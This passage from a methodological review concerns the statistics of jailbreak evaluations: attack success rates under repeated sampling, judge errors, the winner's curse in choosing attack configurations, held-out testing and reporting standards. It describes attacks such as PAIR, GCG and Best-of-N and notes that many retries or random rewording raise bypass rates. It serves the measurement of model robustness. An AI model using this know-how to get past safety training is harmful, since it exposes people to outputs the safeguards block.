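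Chouldechova and colleagues ran such a baseline with the 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, who had given most attacks about 50 attempts but the plain requests only one. The plain requests had an ASR of 31% on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each request at a temperature of 2.0, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%.

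The comparison is only suggestive, because the judges were different and the increase from 31% to 83% reflects a change of temperature as well as 49 more attempts. Some of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, and the 83% may include responses that make no sense. On Llama 3.1 8B, with another judge, Beyer and colleagues found that the best-of-1,000 ASR for plain requests peaked near a temperature of 1.0 and dropped sharply above it as the text became incoherent. Still, a score of 60% with 50 attempts doesn't show that an attack adds anything if the unaltered request might do as well.

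Beyer and colleagues' own results allow a closer comparison because they used the same judge and a temperature of 0.7 for both the attacks and the plain requests. They used 50 responses per request for the attacks, and 10 and 100 for the plain requests, so the matching baseline lies between the last two columns.

| | One response | 50 responses | Plain request, one response | Plain request, 10 responses | Plain request, 100 responses |
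|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 36% | 12% | 31% | 44% |
| PAIR on Gemma 3 1B | 18% | 44% | 7% | 19% | 32% |
| GCG on Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 12% | 31% | 44% |
| GCG on Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 7% | 19% | 32% |

PAIR's ASR on Llama tripled with 50 responses, but there is no clear sign that PAIR did better than repeating the plain request. PAIR did beat repetition on Gemma, and GCG beat it by a wide margin on both models. Without the plain requests for comparison, a reader would attribute the 36% ASR on Llama to PAIR, when the attack itself may have contributed almost nothing.

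Plain repetition is also a weak baseline for an attack designed to exploit many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a stronger one, Best-of-N, which makes a small random change to the request on each attempt. Researchers still need the plain request to measure how much any alteration adds.

### Why one attempt is too few

The one-shot ASR is still not the correct measure of risk, because an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again, and can use software to ask thousands of times. Beyer and colleagues argue that tests that sample only one response at the end of an attack overestimate how robust a model is. Adding more sampling to existing attacks raised their ASR by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of compute.

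The underestimate can be large for models that look safe. On the Llama 2 7B model with extra safety training, GCG succeeded on 6% of requests with one response and 37% with 50. The order of two models can change as well. With GCG and one response, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B, at 25% against 32%. With 50 responses it looked less safe, at 73% against 65%. (All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.)

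One objection is that an attacker must recognise the successful response among the failures. That is easy if the failures are refusals and harder if they are confident but wrong instructions. The 2023 attack's count avoided this problem because its scoring model had to choose one of the 392 responses before the judge saw it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that letting the judge choose instead raised the ASR only modestly. But both models were trained on similar data, so this is weak evidence about how well a person would choose if they couldn't tell whether an answer would work.

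The appropriate *k* also depends on how the attacker accesses the model. A service that suspends an account after several refused requests allows fewer attempts than a model running on the attacker's own computer. A developer may not know which limit will apply, which is a reason to measure the success rate at several values of *k*.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, and the obvious way to predict the result from 100 attempts, which is to treat the observed success rate *c*/*n* as exact, fails when success is rare. A request with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The estimate is then zero, and so is the predicted chance of success over any number of further attempts. The real chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

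Feng and colleagues deal with this by estimating the whole distribution of *p* across requests. Their method, SABER, assumes a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It finds the parameters that best explain the success counts for all the requests together. A request with no successes then counts as one with a low chance, which may or may not be close to zero. For large *k*, the share of requests that remain unbroken falls as a power of *k*, so the forecast from *n* attempts is

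ASR(*k*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*k*)^α.

The parameter α describes how the chances are spread near zero. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share to about 40% of what it was. If α is 0.1, they reduce it only to about 79%, because more of the requests have almost no chance. (One passage in the paper says that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but the formula implies the reverse.)

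Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, the forecasts for 1,000 attempts missed the measured ASR by 1.66 percentage points on average over the 12 combinations. The obvious method missed by 12.04 points. In one case the measured ASR was 75.2%, SABER predicted 74.3% and the obvious method predicted 63.4%. SABER's largest error was six points, and its forecast was too low in nine of the 12 cases. (Other passages give an average error of 1.25 or 1.8 points for the same budgets, but the individual results average to 1.66.)

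Beyer and colleagues' results for plain requests provide a rough outside check on such forecasts. The simplest forecast assumes that going from 100 to 1,000 attempts shrinks the unbroken share by the same factor as going from 10 to 100. At a temperature of 1.0, it predicts ASRs at 1,000 attempts of 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, 50% for Gemma 3 1B and 8% for the Llama 2 model, close to the measured 71%, 51% and 9%. For the Llama 3 model with an added defence, however, it predicts 3%, and the measured figure was 13%. That model had the same ASR at 10 and 100 attempts, with only about three broken requests in each case, which is too little information for a forecast. SABER would use the counts more fully, but it would also forecast poorly from a handful of successes.

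Forecasts much further ahead are riskier. A beta distribution has no group of requests whose chance of success is exactly zero, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a model never complies with half of the requests, the true curve levels off at 50%, as in the second row of the first table. The tests by Feng and colleagues stopped at 1,000 attempts, so they cannot rule out a plateau like that.

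### A curve over the number of attempts

The ranking of attacks can change as *k* grows, just as the ranking of models can. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack called ADV-LLM had a higher ASR than random changes to the text with a single attempt, but random changes overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, random changes had an ASR of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Papers that tested one attempt would therefore rank these attacks differently from papers that tested 50, though each ranking would be correct for the number of attempts tested.

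Plotting ASR against *k* avoids having to choose a single value of *k*. The left end of the curve shows how often one attempt succeeds, and the right end shows the success rate a persistent attacker can expect. Readers can compare two attacks at any budget that both curves cover, and a third curve for the plain request shows how much repetition achieves alone. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting success against budget.

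Plotting the whole curve takes no more responses than computing its last point, because the unbiased estimate gives every point up to *k* = 100 from a log of 100 attempts per request. A paper can use SABER to extend the curve further if it marks the extension as a forecast. More attempts don't make up for a short list of requests. If half of 50 randomly chosen requests are broken, the standard error for the wider population is about seven percentage points, however many attempts each request had.

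### Judge errors add up

The formula for successes also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of *k* harmless responses is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. The following table gives the share of requests that would count as broken even if the model never produced a harmful response.

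| Judge's false-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would be very good by current standards, but it would still mark 39.5% of safe requests as broken after 50 attempts. To keep that share below 5% at 1,000 attempts, the judge could make at most about one such error per 20,000 responses. Confirming a rate that low would take around 60,000 harmless responses with no errors among them. Having people read the responses that the judge flagged takes much less work, since a request needs only one real success to count.

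Repetition can also expose differences between judges. In the earlier test that repeated 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, Qwen3-30B, a language model given written scoring instructions, judged the responses. Nguyen and colleagues also used two other automated judges. One counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and the other was a classifier trained on human preferences.

| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
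|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with instructions | 0% | 50% |

The judges agreed completely when each request got one response, but differed by 50 points when each got 100. A keyword rule that passed 4% of responses would have a 13% chance of passing none of the first 50, but would count about 98% of requests as broken after 100 responses each. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues also read responses themselves and put the success rate at about 42%, which they call an informal estimate based on subjective judgment. That estimate suggests that repetition did uncover real failures, but that the 100% figure was more than double the true rate.

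Judge errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge may repeatedly misread responses to one oddly worded request and make no mistakes on another. Such errors affect fewer requests than the table implies, for the same reason that uneven chances of success lower the best-of-*k* ASR. They are also harder to detect, because several flags on one request look like strong evidence that it was broken.

Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 responses that their judge had flagged as successes. Of the flagged single responses from the ordinary attacks, 59% were real successes. In runs where the judge had flagged exactly one of many responses, the figure was 54%, so nearly half of the requests that depended on a single flag were not really broken.

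After adjusting for these errors, Beyer and colleagues found that most best-of-50 rates barely changed. GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, fell from 65% to 62%. They reasoned that most broken requests had several flagged responses, and one real success is enough for a request to count as broken. With five flags and a 46% chance that each is false, all five would be false only 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes independent errors. If the judge misclassifies all five responses for the same reason, five flags are no better evidence than one. The correction for single attempts is also unclear, because the adjusted rates are about 79% of the original ones rather than the 59% the text implies. The experiment supports the claim that many requests had real successes, but the adjusted rates are less certain than they appear.

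SABER's forecasts have the same problem. Feng and colleagues treat the attack, the model's response and the judge's verdict as one random process, so the method predicts how often the judge will report a success. Both the forecast for 1,000 attempts and the measurement that confirmed it could include the same kind of false alarm.

### Requiring every verdict to agree

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter metric, Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a jailbreak prompt only if all *k* verdicts are harmful. If verdicts are independent and each is harmful with probability *p*, the expected rate is E[ *p*^*k* ], which falls as *k* grows. For a prompt with *p* = 50% and *k* = 10, the consistency rate is 0.1%, while the best-of-10 rate is 99.9%. Both rates can be estimated from the same log, since with *c* harmful verdicts out of *n*, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) is an unbiased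 estimate of *p*^*k*.

They tested four attacks on five open models, with versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as judges. Moving from one verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, which removed its randomness, the ASR no longer fell as *k* rose. The decline therefore measures how often the judge gave different verdicts on the same response, not how often the target model would have refused on another attempt.

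A simpler remedy for inconsistent verdicts is to run the judge without randomness, as that result implies. Neither method corrects a judge that makes the same mistake every time, such as flagging a harmless response in ten runs out of ten.

The stricter rule needs ten verdicts instead of one, and when Monteuuis and colleagues apply it during an attack's search, each candidate prompt also needs ten responses. They describe the overhead of their reporting standard as negligible, which is fair for stating the settings but not for running the extra tests. The rule also biases the success rate sharply downward when the judge misses harmful responses. If a judge recognises a truly harmful response 90% of the time, independently on each call, all ten verdicts will be correct only 35% of the time. A majority vote over the verdicts would reduce random errors in both directions.

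The size of the published effect is also uncertain. The main text mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, where one changed verdict can move a result by ten points, but the appendix calculates its intervals from 1,000 prompts. The introduction says a higher judge temperature inflates the ASR by up to 54 points, but the results describe a 54-point fall, from 86% to 32%, for the Crescendo attack with ten verdicts.

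The all-*k* rule, applied to fresh responses from the target model, measures whether a prompt works reliably. This suits a developer who wants a stable set of test prompts. It is a poor measure of the danger from an attacker who can retry, because a prompt that works half the time would rarely count as a success.

### Choosing the judge

The choice of judge is also part of the configuration, and researchers can make it after seeing the scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much the judge's instructions can change those scores. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 HarmBench requests, without any attack. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the same responses under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm but differed in wording, in whether they gave the judge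 an expert role, and in whether they told it to assess each claim separately.

| Target model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Most of the variation came from wording alone. DeepSeek's rate differed by as much as 20.1 points between three versions of the same instructions that had the same structure and the same kind of role. The average over all 12 sets of instructions was about 26%, but a researcher could make DeepSeek look safer by reporting only the lowest rate, 13.3%, or more dangerous by reporting only the highest, 37.5%. The choice of instructions can also change which of two models has the higher rate. GLM-5 was at 7.9% and Claude Sonnet at 5.8% with one set,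 but they were at 15.0% and 16.8% with another.

This kind of selection differs from the winner's curse. The judge scored the same responses under every instruction and ran at a temperature of zero, so luck in the target model's answers cannot explain the differences. The strictest wording would probably be strict on new requests too, and a larger test would reproduce the gap with narrower error margins. Zhang had no human labels, so nobody can tell from these results which of the 12 figures is closest to the truth.

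Most of the sensitivity comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their rates varied by 39.6 points across the 12 wordings, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. If the categories count in proportion to their size, copyright could move the overall rate by up to about ten points and the rest together by less than three. People may reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and a few words in the instructions can change the verdict. The wording mattered much less for weapons or cybercrime, but Zhang tested only one response per request. With repeated attempts, even a small difference between judges can grow into a large one.

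## Choosing on one set of data and measuring on another

Researchers who choose a template, a parameter value or a judge by looking at results can still measure the chosen setup without bias if they test it on requests that played no part in the choice. Those requests are called the held-out set, and the requests used for choosing are called the development set.

### The procedure

1. Fix the candidates. List every configuration under consideration, together with the judge, the number of attempts per request and the rule for choosing a winner.
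2. Divide the requests at random into a development set and a held-out set. Near-duplicates, such as the 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench, belong on the same side, or the held-out set will partly repeat the development set.
3. Run every configuration on the development set and choose one.
4. Freeze the choice, along with the judge and the list of held-out requests.
5. Run the chosen configuration once on the held-out requests, with fresh attempts.
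6. Report both attack success rates (ASRs), with the number of configurations and requests behind them.

Suppose a team has 50 configurations, all with a true success rate of 20%, and 100 requests. It uses half of the requests as a development set to choose the best configuration and the other half to measure that configuration's success rate. Because of the winner's curse, the winner's rate on the development set will average about 33%. Its expected rate on the held-out requests is its true rate, 20%, because those requests had no influence on which configuration won. A single held-out test is still noisy, with a standard error of 5.7 points, so the result will usually lie between 9% and 31%.

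The held-out test removes luck from the winner's score, but the winner is still not a typical configuration. In the earlier example where the 50 true rates vary around 20%, the winner's average rate would fall from about 37% on the development set to 27.5% on the held-out set, still well above the mean. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, Maple and colleagues found a gap of 29 points between the best rate and the mean, and a held-out test would probably have narrowed it by only a few points.

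The drawback of splitting the requests is that the team has less data to choose on. In the example with varying rates, if the team chose on all 100 requests, it would find a configuration with an average true rate of 28.8% instead of 27.5%, but it would have no fresh requests to measure it on.

In some fields the bias from skipping the held-out test is small. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained image and text classifiers with 30 random settings per run and compared choosing a setting on separate validation data with choosing it on the test set. On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, the two methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same setting. On MRPC, a smaller text benchmark, the figure was 13%. For 20 of 24 pairs of model type and benchmark, the average gain from choosing on the test set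 was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed as long as everyone tuned on the test set.

This is less reassuring for jailbreak tests. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images and the MRPC data had about 4,000 examples, while many attack papers use 50 or 100 requests, so chance differences between configurations are much larger. Tuning is also unequal when a paper compares its own tuned attack with an untuned older one, and Fregonara and colleagues agree that an unequal comparison favours whichever side tuned on the test data.

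### New attempts and new requests

A team could also rerun the winner on the development requests and call the result a fresh measurement. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of chance in such a result, the randomness in running a configuration and the choice of requests. In its notation, μ(*w*, *a*) is the average score of configuration *a* on request *w* over all the randomness in running it. New attempts on old requests give a better estimate of μ for those requests, but the team needs new requests to estimate the average of μ over the population of requests.

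The 50 configurations are again equal, but each one now suits a different random part of the requests. The development score is the same in every row, but the result of a rerun varies.

| Chance of success per attempt | Winner on the 50 development requests | New attempts on the same requests | New attempts on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every request | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% on half of the requests, 0% on the rest | 33% | 23% | 20% |
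| 100% on a fifth of the requests, 0% on the rest | 33% | 33% | 20% |

The last row is the case described earlier, where the model responds without any randomness, so a rerun only repeats the winner's score. In the first row, all the luck came from sampling responses, and a rerun removes it. Real attacks are probably somewhere in between.

Running a configuration again on the same requests shows how reliably it works on that list. Testing it on new requests shows how well it works on requests of that kind, provided that the old and new requests come from the same population. Neither test shows how well it works on other models. The bijection setting that scored 81% on Mistral scored 1% on Llama, so a team that wants to generalise across models has to hold out models too.

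### A benchmark with separate development requests

MLCommons kept the two sets of requests apart in a benchmark that Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. For each attack, the team ran a range of documented configurations on about 15 development requests against three models. They kept the configurations with the highest ASRs and excluded the development requests from the results. The main test used 264 other requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, and eight models whose weights are public. Each model received every request in plain form and in versions altered by the attacks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack, averaged over 11 attacks. (The team left out a twelfth attack because of a limitation in the judge.)

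Choosing a configuration on 15 requests is very noisy. With one response from each of the three models, a configuration gets 45 results. At a true rate of 20%, the standard error is about six points if the 45 are independent and about ten if the models always succeed or fail together. The best of ten equally good configurations would then score between 29% and 36% in development. That luck doesn't inflate the 18.65%. However, choosing on so few requests will often miss the strongest configuration, so the benchmark may understate what the attacks can do. The paper gives neither the number of configurations tried nor their development scores, so readers can't calculate how much the success rate dropped from development to the benchmark.

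The average rise of 7.57 points also combines very different models. The three smaller ones, with at most 31 billion parameters, rose by about 21 points on average. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have fallen slightly on average. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

#### What the screening may do to the rates

The paper acknowledges that its 264 requests are not a random sample. The team sent about 12,000 public prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked these by how many models responded safely and took the top 75 in each category. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category that were clear, direct and easy for the attacks to transform.

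This procedure drops requests that nearly every model handles safely, which probably raises both rates. It also drops requests that many models answer, which lowers the baseline and lets the attacks raise it by more. Favoring requests that are easy to transform probably raises the rate under attack. We can't tell how the 11.08%, the 18.65% or the gap between them would change with randomly chosen requests.

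Chance in the screening had a separate effect. Every request that passed had drawn responses judged unsafe from at least two of 12 models, or 16.7%. When the chosen requests went to the eight tested models, the unsafe response rate was 11.08% overall and 1.56% for violent crimes (three responses out of 192). The tested models may be safer than the 12 screening models, which the paper doesn't name. Judging errors alone could also fill the 75 places in each category. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, about 12% of prompts that never drew an unsafe response would still get two or more flags. With roughly 1,000 prompts per category, about 120 would pass by error, and the ranking favours prompts with few flags.

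This regression to the mean doesn't distort the comparison, because the team measured the baseline again after the screening, and that second measurement is in effect the unaltered control run.

The judge's errors are a more serious problem. The team compared candidate judges on 859 responses with human labels and picked the one with the best balance of errors. They mention no separate labels for testing the chosen judge, so its published error rates may be too low. Even these rates are high, since the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They also can't apply to the benchmark's own responses. A judge with these rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set, but this one flagged 18.65% under attack, so its error rates on the benchmark are unknown. If false alarms were more common under attack, which is plausible because the paper describes those responses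 as harder to judge, they may account for part of the 7.57 points.

#### Overlap between tested models and attack development

MLCommons excludes from testing any model that helped to create or tune the attacks, since such attacks may fit that model unusually well. But one of the eight models tested, Qwen 2.5 7B, had generated the prompts for one attack and was one of the three models used to choose configurations. The team noticed the prompt-generation overlap after running the tests, kept the results and disclosed both overlaps.

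They calculate that removing the attack Qwen generated would lower Qwen's rate under attack by at most (1 − *R*)/10, where *R* is that rate. If *R* were 40%, the limit would be six points. But this limit doesn't account for the choice of configurations, which may have favoured attacks on Qwen throughout. If Qwen's rate were 16 points too high, the average over eight models would be only two points too high, but the average for the three smaller models, which account for nearly all of the rise, would be about five points too high.

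#### Withheld attacks

Outsiders can check very little of this. MLCommons publishes a grade and an overall gap for each model, but it pools results across models when it breaks them down by hazard or attack category. It withholds the attack prompts, configurations and code, which attacks were assigned to which requests, and which models the judge uses. Publishing these could help attackers and would let developers train against the test. Authorised reviewers can see the full records, and so far a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations.

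These are good reasons for secrecy, but an ordinary reader must trust that the development requests stayed out of the results. Secrecy also only partly protects the benchmark, because the 264 requests came from a public practice set. Developers could have trained on the plain versions, and that training would lower the baseline. MLCommons plans to draw later requests from its private set.

### Three parts instead of two

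If a study also tunes a defence, it needs a third set of data. A defence tuned and measured on the same responses will look too strong, just as an attack does when it is chosen and measured on the same responses. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, tested nine fixed attacks on 100 harmful requests and three models. Their defence steers a model away from openings that tend to lead to harmful responses. They sampled 100 continuations for each of 100 possible openings. They used 16 of each opening's continuations to choose the strongest attack for each request, another 16 to tune the defence, and the rest for the final measurement.

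Zhou and Wang repeated the random division 20 times, which gives 100 × 20 = 2,000 instances per model. The repeats reshuffle the same continuations, so they reduce the noise from any one division but add no new requests. The final measurement uses new continuations for old requests, as in the middle results column of the table above, and Zhou and Wang say it doesn't test generalisation to unseen requests.

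Their results show that the criterion for choosing attacks can greatly affect the estimated success rate. On Gemma 3 12B, attacks chosen for their strength without the defence had an estimated 57% chance of producing a harmful response once the defence was on. Attacks chosen for their expected strength against the defence had an 87% chance. On Qwen 3.8 27B, both figures were about 4%.

The amount of selection data also mattered. Using four continuations per opening to choose attacks, instead of 16, lowered the 87% success rate on Gemma to 85%. On Qwen, the success rate of attacks chosen against the defence fell from 4.4% to 1.8%, below the 3.4% for attacks chosen without regard to it. Noise in the selection data can therefore lead to choosing a weaker attack, even though the held-out data measures that attack's success rate without selection bias.

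Zhou and Wang don't report how much the chosen attacks' scores dropped from selection to held-out data, so the study doesn't measure the size of the winner's curse. In a separate experiment, they sampled 10,000 new continuations for each final prompt and called the screening scores "selection-biased".

### When there are too few requests to split

A team with only 50 requests may not want to set aside half of them. It can instead choose and measure on all 50 and widen the margin of error to allow for the choice.

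The simplest way to get a valid interval for the winning configuration is to compute intervals for all the configurations that are probably all correct at once. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error by the number of configurations. For an overall confidence of 95% with 50 configurations, each interval needs a confidence of 1 − 0.05/50, or 99.9%. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain why this works for the winner in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. If all 50 intervals contain their true rates, the winner's interval does too, whichever configuration wins. This holds even when the results are correlated, as they are when all configurations share one list of requests.

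Suppose that the best of 50 configurations succeeds on 17 of 50 requests, or 34%.

| | Confidence of each interval | Interval for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95% | 21% to 49% |
| Bonferroni correction for 50 configurations | 99.9% | 15% to 58% |

If all 50 configurations have a true rate of 20%, the best will reach 17 or more successes in about half of such studies. The uncorrected interval then excludes 20%, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about half of the time. The corrected interval includes 20% but is still centred on the inflated 34%, because the correction widens the interval without removing the bias from the estimate.

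The correction has to count every configuration the team tried, including those it abandoned. Overcounting widens the intervals only slightly, from about 3.29 standard errors on each side for 50 configurations to about 3.66 for 200. With 100 requests and true rates near 20%, correcting for 50 configurations gives a margin of about 13 points, compared with 11 points for an ordinary interval on 50 held-out requests. Splitting is slightly more precise here, but the correction lets the team choose using all 100 requests and gives an interval for every configuration, not just the winner.

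The Bonferroni correction gives wider intervals than necessary when most configurations had no realistic chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian propose a "zoom correction" that assigns nearly all of the permitted error to the close competitors. When one configuration is far ahead, its interval is almost as narrow as the uncorrected one.

#### Inference after selection

Other methods calculate how high the winner's score would tend to be, given that it won. Suppose the winner scored 34%. If the runner-up scored 33%, the winner had to beat 33% to be chosen, so its score is only weak evidence that its true rate is high. The score needs little correction if the runner-up scored 15%, because the winner would have been chosen even with a much lower score.

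The resulting intervals can be extremely wide when the top scores are close. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, reduce this problem by adding randomness to the choice. Their method usually picks the top scorer but sometimes picks a candidate with a close score, with probabilities they control, which makes the correction exact and more stable. In a simulation, standard intervals of this type were about 500% longer than theirs. Splitting the data gave intervals closer in length to theirs but chose noticeably worse candidates.

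They also distinguish marginal from conditional guarantees. A marginal guarantee of 95% holds on average over all the configurations that might win, while a conditional guarantee of 95% holds separately for each configuration when it wins. A paper that names its winning template and makes claims about it needs the conditional guarantee, but the Bonferroni correction gives only the marginal one.

#### Repeated splitting

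A team can also use every request for both choosing and measuring, in different rounds. For example, it can divide 100 requests into five groups of 20, choose a configuration on four groups, measure it on the fifth, and repeat this until it has measured on every group. The average of the five rates uses all 100 requests, and each rate is measured on requests that were not used to choose that round's configuration.

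However, the rounds may choose different configurations, in which case the average describes the rule "choose the best on 80 requests" rather than any one configuration. The rounds also share development requests, so the five results are not independent and the usual formula for a margin of error may be wrong.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues work out a margin of error for a version of this method called SIREN, which takes a frozen shortlist and repeatedly splits a separate pool of requests in two. In each split, one part is used to set a weight for each candidate and the other to measure the weighted result. Their proof requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't directly cover picking the top scorer. In their main experiments the weights are nearly equal. A candidate that scores 34% gets only about 15% more weight than one that scores 20%. For ASRs, that setting would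 give an estimate close to the mean of the shortlist, so a team that wants the winner's rate would need a rule that favors the top scorer much more strongly.

#### A plan registered in advance

With preregistration, the team deposits a dated plan before collecting the results. The plan lists the configurations, the requests, the judge, the grounds for excluding cases and the comparisons the team will report. If it names a single configuration, there is no choice to correct for, and all 100 requests can be used for measurement. If it names 50, readers know to use 50 in a Bonferroni correction. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' method similarly covers comparisons between search budgets only if the researchers fix them beforehand.

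Registration doesn't remove the winner's curse by itself. A team that registers a plan to report the best of 50 candidates, measured on the same requests used to choose it, will get the same inflated 33% as a team with no plan. Registration does stop researchers from quietly changing the candidates or the counting rule afterwards. A public plan could reveal a new attack, but a sealed, dated copy held by a trusted third party would serve the same purpose.

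### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

A held-out set gives an unbiased result only while nobody uses its results to make choices. If a team measures its winner on the held-out requests, dislikes the rate and tries another configuration, the held-out set has become a second development set. If the team does this with ten configurations that each have a true success rate of 20%, the best held-out rate on 50 requests will average 29%.

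Each result can also guide the next attempt. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that correcting for choosing the best of many candidates is easy if the full list existed before anyone saw the held-out data. When earlier results shape later candidates, the correction must also count every candidate the team would have tried if the results had been different.

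The evidence on how fast this happens is mixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that Kaggle competitions frequently revealed significant overfitting when the organisers compared scores on a reused test set with scores on one they used only once. But Fregonara and colleagues cite studies that built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15%, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, and the models kept their ranking. One proposed explanation is that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so researchers have tried fewer distinct candidates than it seems. Attack configurations can differ from each other far more than these models do, and their test sets are much smaller.

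Held-out data stays reliable for longer when each use reveals less about the results. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure that only confirms the development score if the held-out score is close to it, and otherwise returns the held-out score with noise added. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) goes further and releases only decisions, with an error budget that covers every possible sequence of them.

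Suppose a team receives only yes-or-no answers from the held-out set, such as whether a configuration beat a 30% success rate, and otherwise follows a fixed procedure. Ten answers can form 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences, so the procedure can lead to at most that many final configurations. A Bonferroni correction for 1,024 configurations requires a margin of about 4.06 standard errors. At a success rate near 20%, that is 23 percentage points with 50 held-out requests and about seven with 500. A small held-out set can therefore support a single measurement but is poorly suited to repeated ones.

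Reusing a benchmark is riskier when it reports several scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that the common safeguard of responding mainly to clear improvements over the previous best can weaken when "best" has many definitions. A jailbreak benchmark that reports separate rates for 11 hazards and several types of attack gives developers many definitions to aim at.

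## What a report should state

A held-out test can persuade readers only if they know that it took place and how many configurations the team had already tried. Papers often omit this information. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed jailbreak studies and frequently found ambiguous definitions of the attack success rate (ASR), and released code that often lacked the step that computes it. They ran new experiments because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse. Researchers and government bodies have proposed several sets of reporting rules, but each covers only some kinds of selection.

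### Proposals from researchers

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, compare only comparable quantities, choose requests for which a compliant answer really would be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack. On the last point, they cite an earlier paper in which two judges often marked a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. None of these recommendations explicitly requires researchers to say how many configurations they tried.

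To fill that gap, Maple and colleagues want every paper to list its configurations and report the ASR of each one, the best and mean ASR with their sensitivity measure, and the union coverage. They argue that this takes little extra work, since a team that reports its best configuration must already have run the others. That is true only if every configuration ran on every request. A team that abandons weak settings after ten requests can't give the mean ASR or union coverage for the full list of requests, although it can still report the partial results. Their recommendations also don't cover dropped requests, judge errors or held-out data, so a team could follow them all and still publish a best rate inflated by luck.

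Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give a third set of guidelines in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. (Beyer also led the repeated-sampling study described earlier.) They recommend larger benchmarks, results on the full list of requests, documented implementation details, comparisons at equal effort or equal success, and several judges with human checks. They also recommend that papers clearly separate attacks that get one try from attacks that get many.

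Beyer and colleagues support the call for larger benchmarks with simple arithmetic and one worked case. Common lists of harmful requests have 100 to 500 entries, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them, often without explaining which. Even with 150 requests and 75 successes, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%. The worked case is a 2024 paper's claim that OpenAI's o1 model both refused more harmful requests and answered more harmless ones than its competitors. Beyer and colleagues estimate from a published graph that o1 correctly answered 232 of 250 harmless prompts, against 222 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference is four percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6 if the two results are treated as independent, so the public data alone cannot establish the claim. Beyer and colleagues accept the 2024 paper's conclusion because the paper also used larger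 internal data sets.

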